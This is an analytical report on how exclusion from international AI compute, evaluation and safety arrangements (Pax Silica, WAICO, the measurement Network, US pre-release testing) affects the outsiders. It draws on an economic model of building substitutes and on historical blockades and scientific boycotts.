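# Effects of excluding states and developers from shared AI compute, evaluation and safety institutions

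## What the shared institutions provide and who is outside them

Several international arrangements let governments and companies share computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), test AI models together or coordinate research on their safety. None includes every state and developer (a company or laboratory that builds AI models). Exclusion means not inviting a state or developer, removing it, limiting its rights or cutting off its access. Most of the arrangements that governments set up between 2024 and 2026 leave out either China or the United States. Companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to UN News (2026).

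Governments that exclude a rival usually hope to slow it down, to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading or to make membership valuable enough that others will make concessions to join. Critics expect the outsider to replace what it is denied (substitution), end up stronger and have no obligation to tell anyone what it has built. States had the same argument about nuclear technology, satellites and supercomputers long before AI. Which side is right depends in part on what the outsider actually goes without.

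### What an outsider loses

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. An actor without enough of its own can buy chips, apply for time on a shared supercomputer or pay to use somebody else's model. How quickly losing access affects an actor depends on which of these it relied on. A buyer who can no longer order new chips can keep using those already installed while rivals move to faster generations. A research group whose time on a shared machine runs out keeps its results but has nowhere to run the next experiment. A customer of a hosted model may lose access overnight, because the trained parameters never leave the developer's servers. Open-weight models carry less of this risk because their developers publish the parameters, and nobody can recall a copy that a user has already downloaded.

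EuroHPC, the body through which the European Union and partner countries buy and run supercomputers together, provides computing time. Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI infrastructure and minerals, offers less direct support. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 funding call from the US State Department, which expects to make three agreements ranging from $1 million to $50 million. The money would pay for a platform that records where goods come from and speeds shipments of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports. Those outside Pax Silica therefore miss out on faster shipping and perhaps some investment, but they don't lose computing time.

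Joining Pax Silica does not secure access to models either. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a July 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a dialogue that keeps speakers anonymous. Speakers reported that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to US frontier models (the most capable models of their time), because the US government had held up the release of one of them, Fable 5.

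How much a loss of compute matters also depends on where the machines are. On 1 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15%. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) notes that this leaves 10% for the rest of the world. The figures describe 2025 and cover only the largest known clusters, according to Onmanorama (2026), so they miss any that their owners keep secret. They also show only where the clusters are, and the users may be elsewhere. A company in Nairobi, for example, can rent machines in Virginia as long as the owner and the US government allow it.

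Given these shares, exclusion affects some outsiders much more than others. China has a fifth of the American total and a large industry of its own. Onmanorama reports 35 notable models from Chinese institutions in 2025, compared with 59 from American ones and 13 from everywhere else. Most other countries have no such base. They often depend on AI that they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt, according to UN News's (2026) summary of the panel's findings. For them, the most likely replacement for an American supplier is a Chinese one. Speakers at the July forum said that several firms were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or afford.

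Evaluation is the systematic testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. The main shared institution for it is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), in which ten members' public institutes work on common testing methods. Much of this work is public, which limits what outsiders miss. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) links to the Network's first guidance document, which covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings under which a model runs, scoring, and ways to draw out a model's full ability. A laboratory in Beijing can read this guidance, but it cannot help write it or take part in the joint exercises through which institutes learn whether their results agree.

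Outsiders get less access to more dangerous material. Canada's institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, argues for openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold sensitive details. These include test data on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and what testers have learned about breaking a model's defences. Newcomers would find these details the hardest to work out alone, but members also have the best reasons to withhold them.

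Access to unreleased models is even scarcer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has agreements with five developers to test models before release. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before its public release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order states no purpose for this period beyond deciding whether the scheme covers the model, and that the scheme's link to CAISI's testing is unclear. Still, a government without such an arrangement gets access to a new model only when its citizens do, so it starts preparing for misuse late. A developer without one loses less, mainly the testers' advice, because the order disclaims any licensing requirement and the company can release its model anyway.

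Safety research is the hardest of the shared goods to withhold from outsiders, since researchers publish most of their findings. Incident reports, which record how AI systems have failed or caused harm, are partly open to outsiders. California's SB 53 provides for public reporting in four risk categories. At the July forum, though, some speakers complained that they could see little of developers' internal precautions, and suggested separating what developers should publish from what they should show only to institutions and evaluators. If regulators adopted that idea, membership would be more valuable and outsiders would know less. Officials who meet every few months also know whom to call when a model behaves strangely, and outsiders lose these personal contacts, which published documents can't replace.

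### Ways of being outside

An actor may be outside an institution because it was never invited. India was not among the seven countries that launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and Indian commentators and opposition politicians asked why. It signed ten weeks later, on 20 February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026). Ten weeks is too short for a country to build anything in response, so the case is better evidence of how quickly an outsider can be admitted than of how exclusion affects industry.

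Being removed differs from never being admitted, because the actor has already arranged its work around what it loses. There is little evidence so far on removal from the AI institutions. The Network's membership list in July 2026 matched the one in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* from December 2025. Older fields have clearer cases. For example, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024.

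Lesser rights are common in Pax Silica. Estonia has observer status, which its Foreign Ministry presents as a way into cooperation on hardware, minerals and energy. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the partnership's principles in a separate joint statement. Full signatories are not all equal either. On 15 November 2026, ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration and proposed five working groups on subjects including supply chains and security, as Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) reported. In the declaration, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the ten restated a commitment to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". The European Union and Germany, both Pax Silica signatories since June, did not sign it.

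Export controls are government rules that require permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They can deny an actor an input regardless of which institutions it belongs to. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a Chinese company would still face those restrictions if China joined the Network. A country outside every AI institution, meanwhile, may still be free to buy the best chips on the market. When an actor is both subject to export controls and outside the Network, as China is, it is easy to mistake its response to the chip restrictions for a response to being outside the Network.

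Finally, some actors decline to join. The clearest example involves the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States has not signed, although China's foreign ministry says that it welcomes more members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Counting the United States as excluded would be misleading, because the country with three-quarters of the largest machines' computing power would then become the main example of an outsider that thrived.

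Counting states that refused membership as excluded would be just as much an error in less obvious cases. Any claim about the effects of exclusion compares what an actor did with what it would have done if admitted. A state that turned down a place could have had the benefits and preferred something else, so whatever it builds afterwards reflects that preference. States with strong programmes of their own are also the most likely to refuse, so counting them as excluded would make exclusion appear to strengthen programmes. The two cases also differ in practice, because offering membership to a state that has already refused it changes nothing.

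Declining an invitation is much like being excluded when the invitation carries conditions that the organizers know the invitee cannot accept. A fair test is whether the state or developer could have joined on the same terms as existing members. Other countries stay away because they lack the means to take part. Global Issues reports that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Some of the 118 may have been excluded and others may have had nobody to send, but the figure does not separate the two groups.

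### Membership in December 2026

Pax Silica and WAICO have both grown quickly, so older membership counts are out of date. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founders and 25 signatories by August. Paraguay became the 26th in October, according to ABC Color's *Gobierno firma con EE.UU. ceder energía y tierras raras para centros IA* (2026). WAICO began with 29 signatories on 16 July, according to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. In November, 曹 and 孙 put the number of founding members at 38.

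| Institution | Founded | Members | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | November 2024 | Ten: Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | China, India |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | 26 signatories, including the US, Japan, South Korea, India, the UK and the EU | China; Canada, Estonia and Taiwan have lesser roles |
| WAICO | July 2026 | 38 founding members, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa | US, EU, UK, Japan |
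| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 2025, by General Assembly resolution | Panel: 40 experts from all five UN regions. Dialogue: all 193 member states | No state; the US took part at working level |
| EuroHPC | 2018 | EU, its member states and partner countries, including the UK since 2024 | US, China |
| US testing agreements with developers (CAISI) | 2024 and May 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Chinese developers; Meta is not among the five |

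The American and Chinese groupings overlap slightly. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from the car and technology site Supercar Blondie, gives the fullest list of WAICO's first signatories. It includes Kenya, a member of the Network, and Kazakhstan, which had signed the Pax Silica declaration three weeks earlier. It also includes ten African states, which is hard to reconcile with the remark at the July forum that WAICO had few African participants. Kenya and Kazakhstan evidently saw no need to choose a side, and exclusion from one grouping may do little harm to states in their position while the other remains open to them.

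The UN bodies have the widest participation but have so far imposed the fewest binding obligations. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying that this would politicise its evidence. Neither body allocates computing time or arranges early access to models, so taking part in them cannot make up for losing either.

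### Four questions about the outsider

People who say that exclusion "worked" or "backfired" may be talking about quite different results. It helps to ask four things separately.

Budgets, new laws and construction sites show whether an excluded actor is trying to build a replacement. Only the effort beyond what the actor had already planned counts as an effect of exclusion, because ambitious states often want their own systems anyway. Some also hedge by starting on an alternative in case they lose access.

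Whether an excluded actor succeeds in replacing what the shared institutions provide depends on what the replacement can do, how much it costs and how late it arrives, compared with what the actor would have had as a member. A computer that arrives eight years late may be useless for winning a commercial market but adequate for designing a weapon.

Verification means checking, without relying on a party's word, whether it keeps an agreement. Members of a shared programme routinely see much of one another's work. When a member leaves, the others lose that access to its work, though they may still be able to check some of it. If an outsider publishes its model's parameters, anyone with enough hardware can test the model, but they cannot check how it was trained or test models the outsider has not released.

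Membership is a poor guide to whether a state accepts common rules. China has no seat in the Network, but two of the UN panel's 40 members are Chinese, as Fudan University notes. Speakers at the July forum observed that the risk categories of the International AI Safety Report, a public scientific review, appear in Chinese AI law. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously without further evidence, so using the same risk categories may not lead states to agree on limits.

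Exclusion can weaken a competitor but also leave its rivals knowing much less about it. An excluded state or developer may spend heavily and still fall well short of the leaders, and it may stop admitting inspectors in the meantime.

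## How an excluded actor decides whether to build its own

A state or developer that might lose a shared system can keep relying on it or build a version of its own. Building is partly a form of insurance: it costs money now and pays off mainly if access ends, although some actors also want their own system for other reasons. As a simple illustration, suppose that the actor builds if

(1 − p)qV + S > C

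Here p is the chance that shared access continues, V is the value of the capability to the actor, and q is the quality of a home-built version relative to the shared one. S is the value of owning the system whether or not shared access continues, such as status or armed forces that don't depend on a foreign supplier. C is the cost of building.

The rule comes from comparing the actor's expected value with and without its own system. Without one, the actor has the capability only while access lasts, which is worth pV on average. With one, it can use the shared system while access lasts and its own afterwards, which is worth pV + (1 − p)qV + S on average, minus the cost C. Both expressions include pV, so it cancels out.

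The table works through some hypothetical cases in which V is 100 and q is 0.6.

| Situation | p | S | C | Gain from building, before cost | Does the actor build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access is fairly secure | 0.9 | 0 | 30 | 6 | No |
| Access is under threat | 0.4 | 0 | 30 | 36 | Yes |
| The actor is excluded | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 | Yes |
| The actor is excluded and building is expensive | 0 | 0 | 80 | 60 | No |
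| Access is certain but ownership matters | 1 | 40 | 30 | 40 | Yes |

An actor facing a cost of 80 doesn't build even when excluded, so it goes without the capability. An actor that values ownership at 40 builds even with assured access, so exclusion doesn't change its decision. Losing assured access entirely changes the decision only if C is between S and S + qV. People who expect exclusion to slow a rival assume C is above this range, while people who expect it to create a new programme assume C is within it.

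An excluded actor can still be harmed even if it builds a replacement. In the table's third case, the actor spends 30 on a system worth 60, which leaves it with 30. With assured access it would have had 100, minus the price of access.

An excluded actor can sometimes use another supplier instead of building its own version. Suppose the shared version is worth 100 to the actor, a home-built version 60 and a rival's version 40. Access to the rival's version reduces the gain from building from 60 to 20, so if building costs 30, the actor would take the rival's version. Open-weight models make it cheap for many states to use another supplier.

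A single figure for q also can't show the large differences between tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, a ratio of about 0.6. But it finished the whole attack in only one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven, so a user who needs the whole job done would put q far below 0.6.

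### Building before access ends

A threat of exclusion lowers p while the actor still has access. With the numbers above and a cost of 30, building a replacement as a hedge becomes worthwhile once p falls below 0.5. The relevant p is the chance that access will continue once the replacement is ready, so a state whose project would take eight years has to guess what its supplier will do then. A cautious government may also build at a higher p than the rule implies, because it prefers the sure cost of building to the risk of losing a vital service.

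Woodward and Rogoyski argue that Europe, Russia and China paid for their own satellite navigation systems because the United States could deny them its Global Positioning System (GPS) in a crisis. Those systems cost tens of billions of dollars in total. However, armed forces also use them, so some of that spending might have happened whatever the United States promised. In AI, many users had less reason to count on continued access after June 2026, when a US export control order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide.

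An actor can start hedging by building a partial system. Suppose this system is only 0.3 times as good as the shared one but costs 5. At p = 0.8 it is worth 6, so the actor builds it. The actor does not yet build the full system, which is worth 12 but costs 30. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a similar approach for states without frontier developers. They estimate that domestic infrastructure for running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas training frontier models costs billions. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, also treat independence as a matter of degree. In their model, a government divides its budget among data, compute, models and local norms so that an extra dollar brings the same return in each. It opens up to foreign partners until the added exposure outweighs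 the benefit.

A home-built system can also be worth having even if nobody cuts off access. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant state that supplies an input, such as a payment system, and can demand concessions by threatening to withdraw it. Other governments set their policies first, expecting these demands. Their firms give in only if doing so hurts them less than losing the input would, so a better home alternative limits how much the dominant state can demand. In the rule above, this bargaining power belongs in S because the actor has it even if access continues. But it has value only because exclusion is possible, so an actor with a high S might not have built its own system without that threat.

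Home alternatives are also poor in the model because a payment system works better the more people use it, and a national system has few users, which keeps q low. Even so, countries in the basic version of the model abandon the shared system completely. Each ignores that its departure makes the system less useful to the rest, and all end up worse off than if there had been neither coercion nor defences against it.

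For this reason, a dominant supplier can gain by limiting its own freedom to coerce, for instance through an international organisation. That raises p and keeps others in its network. Clayton and colleagues also find that a supplier's power rises steeply as it nears full control of an input. Controlling 95% rather than 85% makes a large difference, because that extra 10% can be a workable alternative for a medium-sized economy. If AI is similar, a fairly small second supplier could greatly weaken a threat of exclusion.

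Such a promise has to be believable, and Woodward and Rogoyski doubt it would be. They note that Europe built its own navigation system despite decades of alliance with the United States. They think the problem is worse in AI because private companies own the models and have legal duties to shareholders, creditors and their home government. American developers have a commercial reason to keep serving foreign customers, who provide a growing share of their revenue, but the June order overrode it.

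### How quality and cost change with time

The rule describes a single moment, and an actor that would not build today may do so later. Manufacturers often get better at making a product by making more of it, which economists call learning by doing. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz 2005) models a new industry whose costs fall as its total past output grows, until it has nothing left to learn. If its starting costs are too high, customers buy only the foreign product and the industry never begins, however good it might have become. Exclusion removes the foreign product, which gives home firms a protected market without a tariff.

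But protection isn't always worth its cost. The Mill–Bastable test requires that an industry eventually survive without protection and that the total benefits of protection exceed its total costs. An excluded state can't apply this test in the usual way, because somebody else has decided to close its market, but it can still decide how much to spend on learning. In Melitz's model, if future benefits count almost as much as present ones, the best subsidy per unit equals the gap between today's cost and the cost once learning ends, so it shrinks as the industry improves.

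*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates a learning rate of about 22% in chip manufacturing, using data from 2004 to 2019. This conventionally means that unit cost falls by about 22% each time cumulative output doubles. If the whole cost of a programme fell this way, a cost of 80 would drop to about 62 after one doubling and 49 after two. Building is worth 60 to the excluded actor in the table, so it would become worthwhile after the second doubling. Someone still has to pay for the early output, so such programmes usually need the backing of a state or a very patient company.

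Exclusion can slow the same learning. Melitz assumes that firms learn nothing from abroad, but Goldberg and colleagues find that chipmakers learn a great deal from foreign firms. When they leave foreign learning out of their estimates, learning by doing looks much weaker. They suggest that knowledge spreads through shared customers and suppliers, joint research, licences, investment and the hiring of engineers, and they point out that firms can choose to cut a country off. An excluded industry may therefore gain customers at home but lose access to the foreign firms it learns from.

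The cost of matching a given level of AI ability falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for less than ten million in 2026. But q measures quality relative to the shared system, which also improves, so a home-built model that isn't updated falls further behind every year. The cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 specialised chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state other than the United States and China is credibly on the way to an independent frontier capability. For frontier training, then, most states resemble the actor in the table that faces a cost of 80.

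### When scarcity redirects research

Exclusion may also change what researchers try to invent. The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. By this reasoning, an actor that can't buy enough chips will learn to manage with fewer.

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two opposing forces on invention. The price effect favours inventions that make better use of scarce inputs, because those inputs are expensive. The market size effect favours inventions for abundant inputs, because more people can use them. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily users can switch between inputs with existing methods. An elasticity of 2 means that when the relative price of an input rises by 1%, users cut its quantity relative to the other input by about 2%.

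Suppose the price of chips doubles relative to researchers' pay. If the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is 0.5, a laboratory cuts its chips per researcher by only about 29%, so its spending on chips rises by about 41% relative to its spending on pay. Saving chips becomes more valuable, and research shifts towards it. If the elasticity is 2, the laboratory cuts its chips per researcher by 75% and its relative spending on them halves. It has largely switched to hiring people, so it gains less from inventing ways to save chips. Scarcity therefore directs research towards saving an input when the elasticity is below one, meaning that the input is hard to replace with existing methods. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) applies the same reasoning to energy. Its estimates imply that energy-saving technology should advance where energy is scarce, and it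 finds no such advance in the Netherlands while natural gas was abundant there.

Research can change direction without progressing faster overall. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) shows that a shortage of labour encourages technological advance if new technology makes an extra worker less valuable, and discourages it if new technology makes an extra worker more valuable. The same mathematics applies to other inputs. A method that does a fixed job with half the chips makes an extra chip less valuable, so a shortage encourages its development. A training method that pays off only on very large clusters makes extra chips more valuable, and a laboratory without such clusters has little reason to work on it. Scarcity also lowers firms' profits and leaves fewer users for a new technology, and in most standard models of economic growth it slows innovation. Economic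 historians have tested these ideas on wartime blockades and other interruptions of supply.

It is uncertain how easily AI developers can replace chips with people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the basic model, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so researchers could readily make up for missing compute. Another version assumes that research depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the scale of the largest models, and that these experiments get more expensive as models grow. In that version the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would have nothing useful to do without more compute.

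The study has only 27 observations, one for each company and year. It also assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Later work has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments, for training and for running models as separate possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

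If the elasticity is close to zero, a laboratory short of chips has the strongest reason to invent ways of saving them but may lack the chips to test its ideas. Most industries have less of this problem. For example, an engineer designing a motor without rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, needs few of them for the work.

### What would have happened otherwise

A rival programme that follows exclusion may have had other causes. The actor may have valued ownership enough to build anyway, or falling costs may have made the programme affordable at about the same time. Governments are also most likely to exclude states whose ambitions already worry them, so excluded states would be more likely than others to build their own programmes even if exclusion had no effect.

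The effect of exclusion on an actor's capability is the capability it has when excluded minus the capability it would have had as a member. Suppose that a state's ability to build its own systems rises from 20 to 60 in the ten years after its exclusion. That increase of 40 is not enough to determine the effect. If membership would have brought training and joint projects that raised the state's ability to 75, then exclusion lowered its ability by 15. If the state would instead have relied on the shared system and reached only 30, then exclusion raised its ability by 30.

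Access to foreign technology can help an actor build its own or discourage it from trying. Goldberg and colleagues found no chip industry outside the United States that developed without substantial foreign technology, and some states drew on civil nuclear aid in later weapons work. But in Melitz's model, an industry with high starting costs never begins while imports are available. Clayton and colleagues add that a dominant supplier may press its customers to use fewer home-made alternatives. The effect of exclusion also depends on which capability one measures. A member may be able to use an excellent shared system but unable to build even a poor one, so exclusion could reduce what it can use now and increase what it can build later.

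The dates of a state's plans help show whether exclusion led it to build its own system or whether it wanted one anyway. If the state had approved a design and a budget before it was excluded, the exclusion did not start the programme. But its planners may have been hedging against an expected cutoff, so their stated reasons matter as well as the date. A plan made when access seemed safe is better evidence that the state wanted its own system anyway.

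Exclusion can also speed up a programme that already exists. Its effect should be measured against the programme's earlier growth. A budget of 100 growing by 10% a year would reach about 161 after five years. If growth rose to 25% a year after exclusion, the budget would reach about 305 instead. Exclusion could account for at most 144 of that increase of 205, and less if the state's other research budgets also grew faster.

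Comparing an excluded actor with similar actors that kept their access gives some idea of what membership would have done for it. Goldberg and colleagues compare China with Asian allies of the United States that followed similar policies. China's subsidies were not unusual for the size of its market, yet it struggled to reach the most advanced chips, which they attribute to its poorer access to foreign technology. This suggests exclusion held China back, but the comparison is imperfect, partly because Taiwan had a long head start, its government having founded the chipmaker TSMC in 1987.

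A stronger test compares parts of an economy that depended on the denied input to different degrees. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) does this for rare earths. Their world prices rose by factors of 10 to 45 after China tightened its export restrictions in 2010. The paper ranks manufacturing industries by how much they used rare earths and how hard the materials were to replace, then compares the industries' growth before and after 2010. Outside China, patents for using rare earths more efficiently rose faster than other patents in the same industries. For each standard deviation of exposure, the change in an industry's annual export growth after 2010 was 0.35 percentage points higher. Exposed industries in China, where rare earths were still plentiful, showed no similar gain.

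These figures compare industries with one another, so they don't show that the affected countries became richer. In the model Alfaro and colleagues fitted to the data, foreign countries still lost a little overall, although new technology offset nearly all of the damage. With technology held fixed, as it roughly is in the first years, production in the exposed industries moves towards China, but once firms have had time to innovate, those industries expand abroad instead.

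Case studies of states rarely have hundreds of industries to compare, but the same approach can work with fewer. If an excluded state advances just as quickly in fields where it kept its foreign partners as in fields where it lost them, exclusion probably didn't drive its progress.

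## What blockades and scientific boycotts did to those cut off

Wars sometimes cut parts of a country off from foreign goods or ideas while other parts keep most of their access, so economists can compare the two. Three studies make this comparison for French cotton spinning under Napoleon, British textile machinery during the American Civil War and university science after 1914. The French spinners expanded and the British inventors adapted, but the scientists published less.

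### French spinners without British competition

In the mid-eighteenth century, Britain and France each spun about 3 million pounds of cotton yarn a year. British inventors then mechanised spinning. By 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, which spin several threads at once, and France had 900. When Napoleon's blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

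Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, but France got around the ban. French industrial spies obtained designs, the royal government paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders, and a mill owner in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain. French spinners therefore knew roughly how to do the work but lacked practice, and they blamed British competition for keeping them small.

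In 1806 Napoleon closed the ports under his control to British goods, hoping to ruin British exporters. He did not want to help French cotton firms, which depended on imported raw cotton, and he later offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead. His troops enforced the ban fairly well in northern Europe. Enforcement was weaker in the south, where the British navy controlled the Mediterranean and a Spanish revolt opened a land route into France from 1808. British yarn that had once crossed the Channel now often reached northern France through Spain, Malta or Germany.

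Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this uneven enforcement to measure how protection from British yarn affected French spinning. According to the paper's 2015 draft, Juhász used shipping records to work out the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district), treating sea travel as much cheaper than land travel. The average route grew from the equivalent of 379 kilometres over land to 1,055, and routes to the north-west grew by the largest proportion. Juhász then compared the number of mechanical spindles per person in 88 departments in 1803 and 1812.

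The number of spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million in those nine years. Much of the growth was along the Channel coast, while firms near the Spanish border went bankrupt. Juhász compared a department at the 75th percentile of route lengthening with one at the 25th. The predicted difference in growth was about as large as the average department's spinning capacity in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition, showed no such pattern, so a general boom in the north is an unlikely explanation.

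The effect outlasted the blockade. For each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of its protection, it had two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Industrial output per person was also higher in the protected departments in 1860, but by 1896 Juhász could no longer detect a difference.

These long-run figures are less certain than the wartime ones. Juhász had to isolate the part of each department's 1812 capacity that came from its longer trade route, and the statistical link between the two was weaker than economists usually want for this method. France also kept tariffs on British cotton goods after 1815, so its spinners never had to match British prices at home. Exports provide a partial check, since France had been a net importer of cotton goods before the wars, but by 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5% of its exports.

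Even so, French spinning did not catch up with Britain's. In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, a critique on an economic history blog, Pseudoerasmus (2016) points out that the French industry still looked backward around 1860 and that hand-powered spinning lasted longer there than in Britain, and attributes part of this to the tariffs. The two accounts are compatible, because an industry can survive and export while remaining well behind the leader.

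French customers also paid for the expansion through higher prices. In Eure, a northern department, yarn cost two to three times what Londoners had paid before the blockade, partly because raw cotton had become expensive too.

### British mills without American cotton

British mills bought 77% of their cotton from the United States in 1860 and 17% from India. After the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports, and the mills lost their main source of cotton. British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. India's share of British cotton imports reached 74% in 1862.

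Indian cotton was hard to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the saw gins that removed seeds from American cotton cut Indian fibres short. Traders also added dirt and salt water to make the bales heavier. Mills needed better gins, better machines for opening and beating the compressed cotton, and better carding machines to comb out the dirt.

Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, showed that inventors turned to the problems of processing Indian cotton during the American Civil War. In a 2014 manuscript of the article, Hanlon sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 groups of machinery for preparing and spinning fibre, three of which mattered most for Indian cotton. Those three groups accounted for about 4–6% of the patents before the war and more than 15% during it. Their patents roughly tripled relative to those in the other 19 groups. The share peaked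 in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867.

Counting patents can exaggerate progress, because many patents are worthless. Hanlon therefore also counted patents whose owners paid to renew them after three years, as fewer than a fifth did. The number of renewed patents rose at least as steeply as the number of all patents, although with only three affected groups the result fails the strictest statistical test Hanlon applied. Factory records also show that machinery changed. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, had sold no cotton gins before the war and went through four designs in four years. It also took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines that customers already owned.

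The new machines seem to have worked. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted about 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 and between 15.5% and 17.9% by 1866–1868. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at first, as expected when a material becomes more plentiful, but from October 1862 it recovered to its pre-war level even though Indian cotton remained plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, but supplies of both were too small to attract many inventors, and their relative prices mostly stayed low.

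In the terms of directed technical change theory, inventors worked more on the substitute that had become abundant than on ways to use less of the scarce material. They had reason to expect a large market for the substitute. By 1862 some observers thought the American South might never again grow as much cotton, especially without slavery. A shortage that everyone expected to end within months would probably have prompted fewer inventions.

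Hanlon acknowledges that machine makers may have learned by doing as they switched to equipment for Indian cotton, without deliberately directing their research. Either way, invention reduced the damage from the blockade but did not prevent it. British firms sold machinery all over the world, and Hanlon suggests that mills in Japan, China, continental Europe and India, which relied more on Indian cotton, may have gained more than British spinners.

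### Scientists without foreign research

The First World War split the leading scientific countries between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, including Germany and Austria-Hungary. German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war. Many German scientists publicly supported their country's conduct, and in response Allied scientists founded the International Research Council, which kept scientists from the Central Powers out of its associations and most international meetings until 1926. Germany sent 174 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1908 but none in 1920 or 1924, because the organisers did not invite its mathematicians.

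Journals also arrived late. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the delay from arrival stamps in Harvard's library. A German chemistry journal took 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 in the early 1920s.

Iaria and colleagues then examined citations in 35,126 papers. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share going to work from home, a drop they put at about 85%. Ignorance of the newer work explains the drop better than a refusal to credit it, because scientists went on citing enemy papers from before the war about as much as one would expect. Scientists in neutral countries such as Switzerland and Sweden did not reduce their foreign citations.

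To find out whether this loss affected scientists' own work, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on leading research from the enemy camp with fields that had relied on leading research from home, counting a paper as leading if it ended up among the most cited 1% in its subject. For example, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research had gone to the enemy camp, mostly to Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'.

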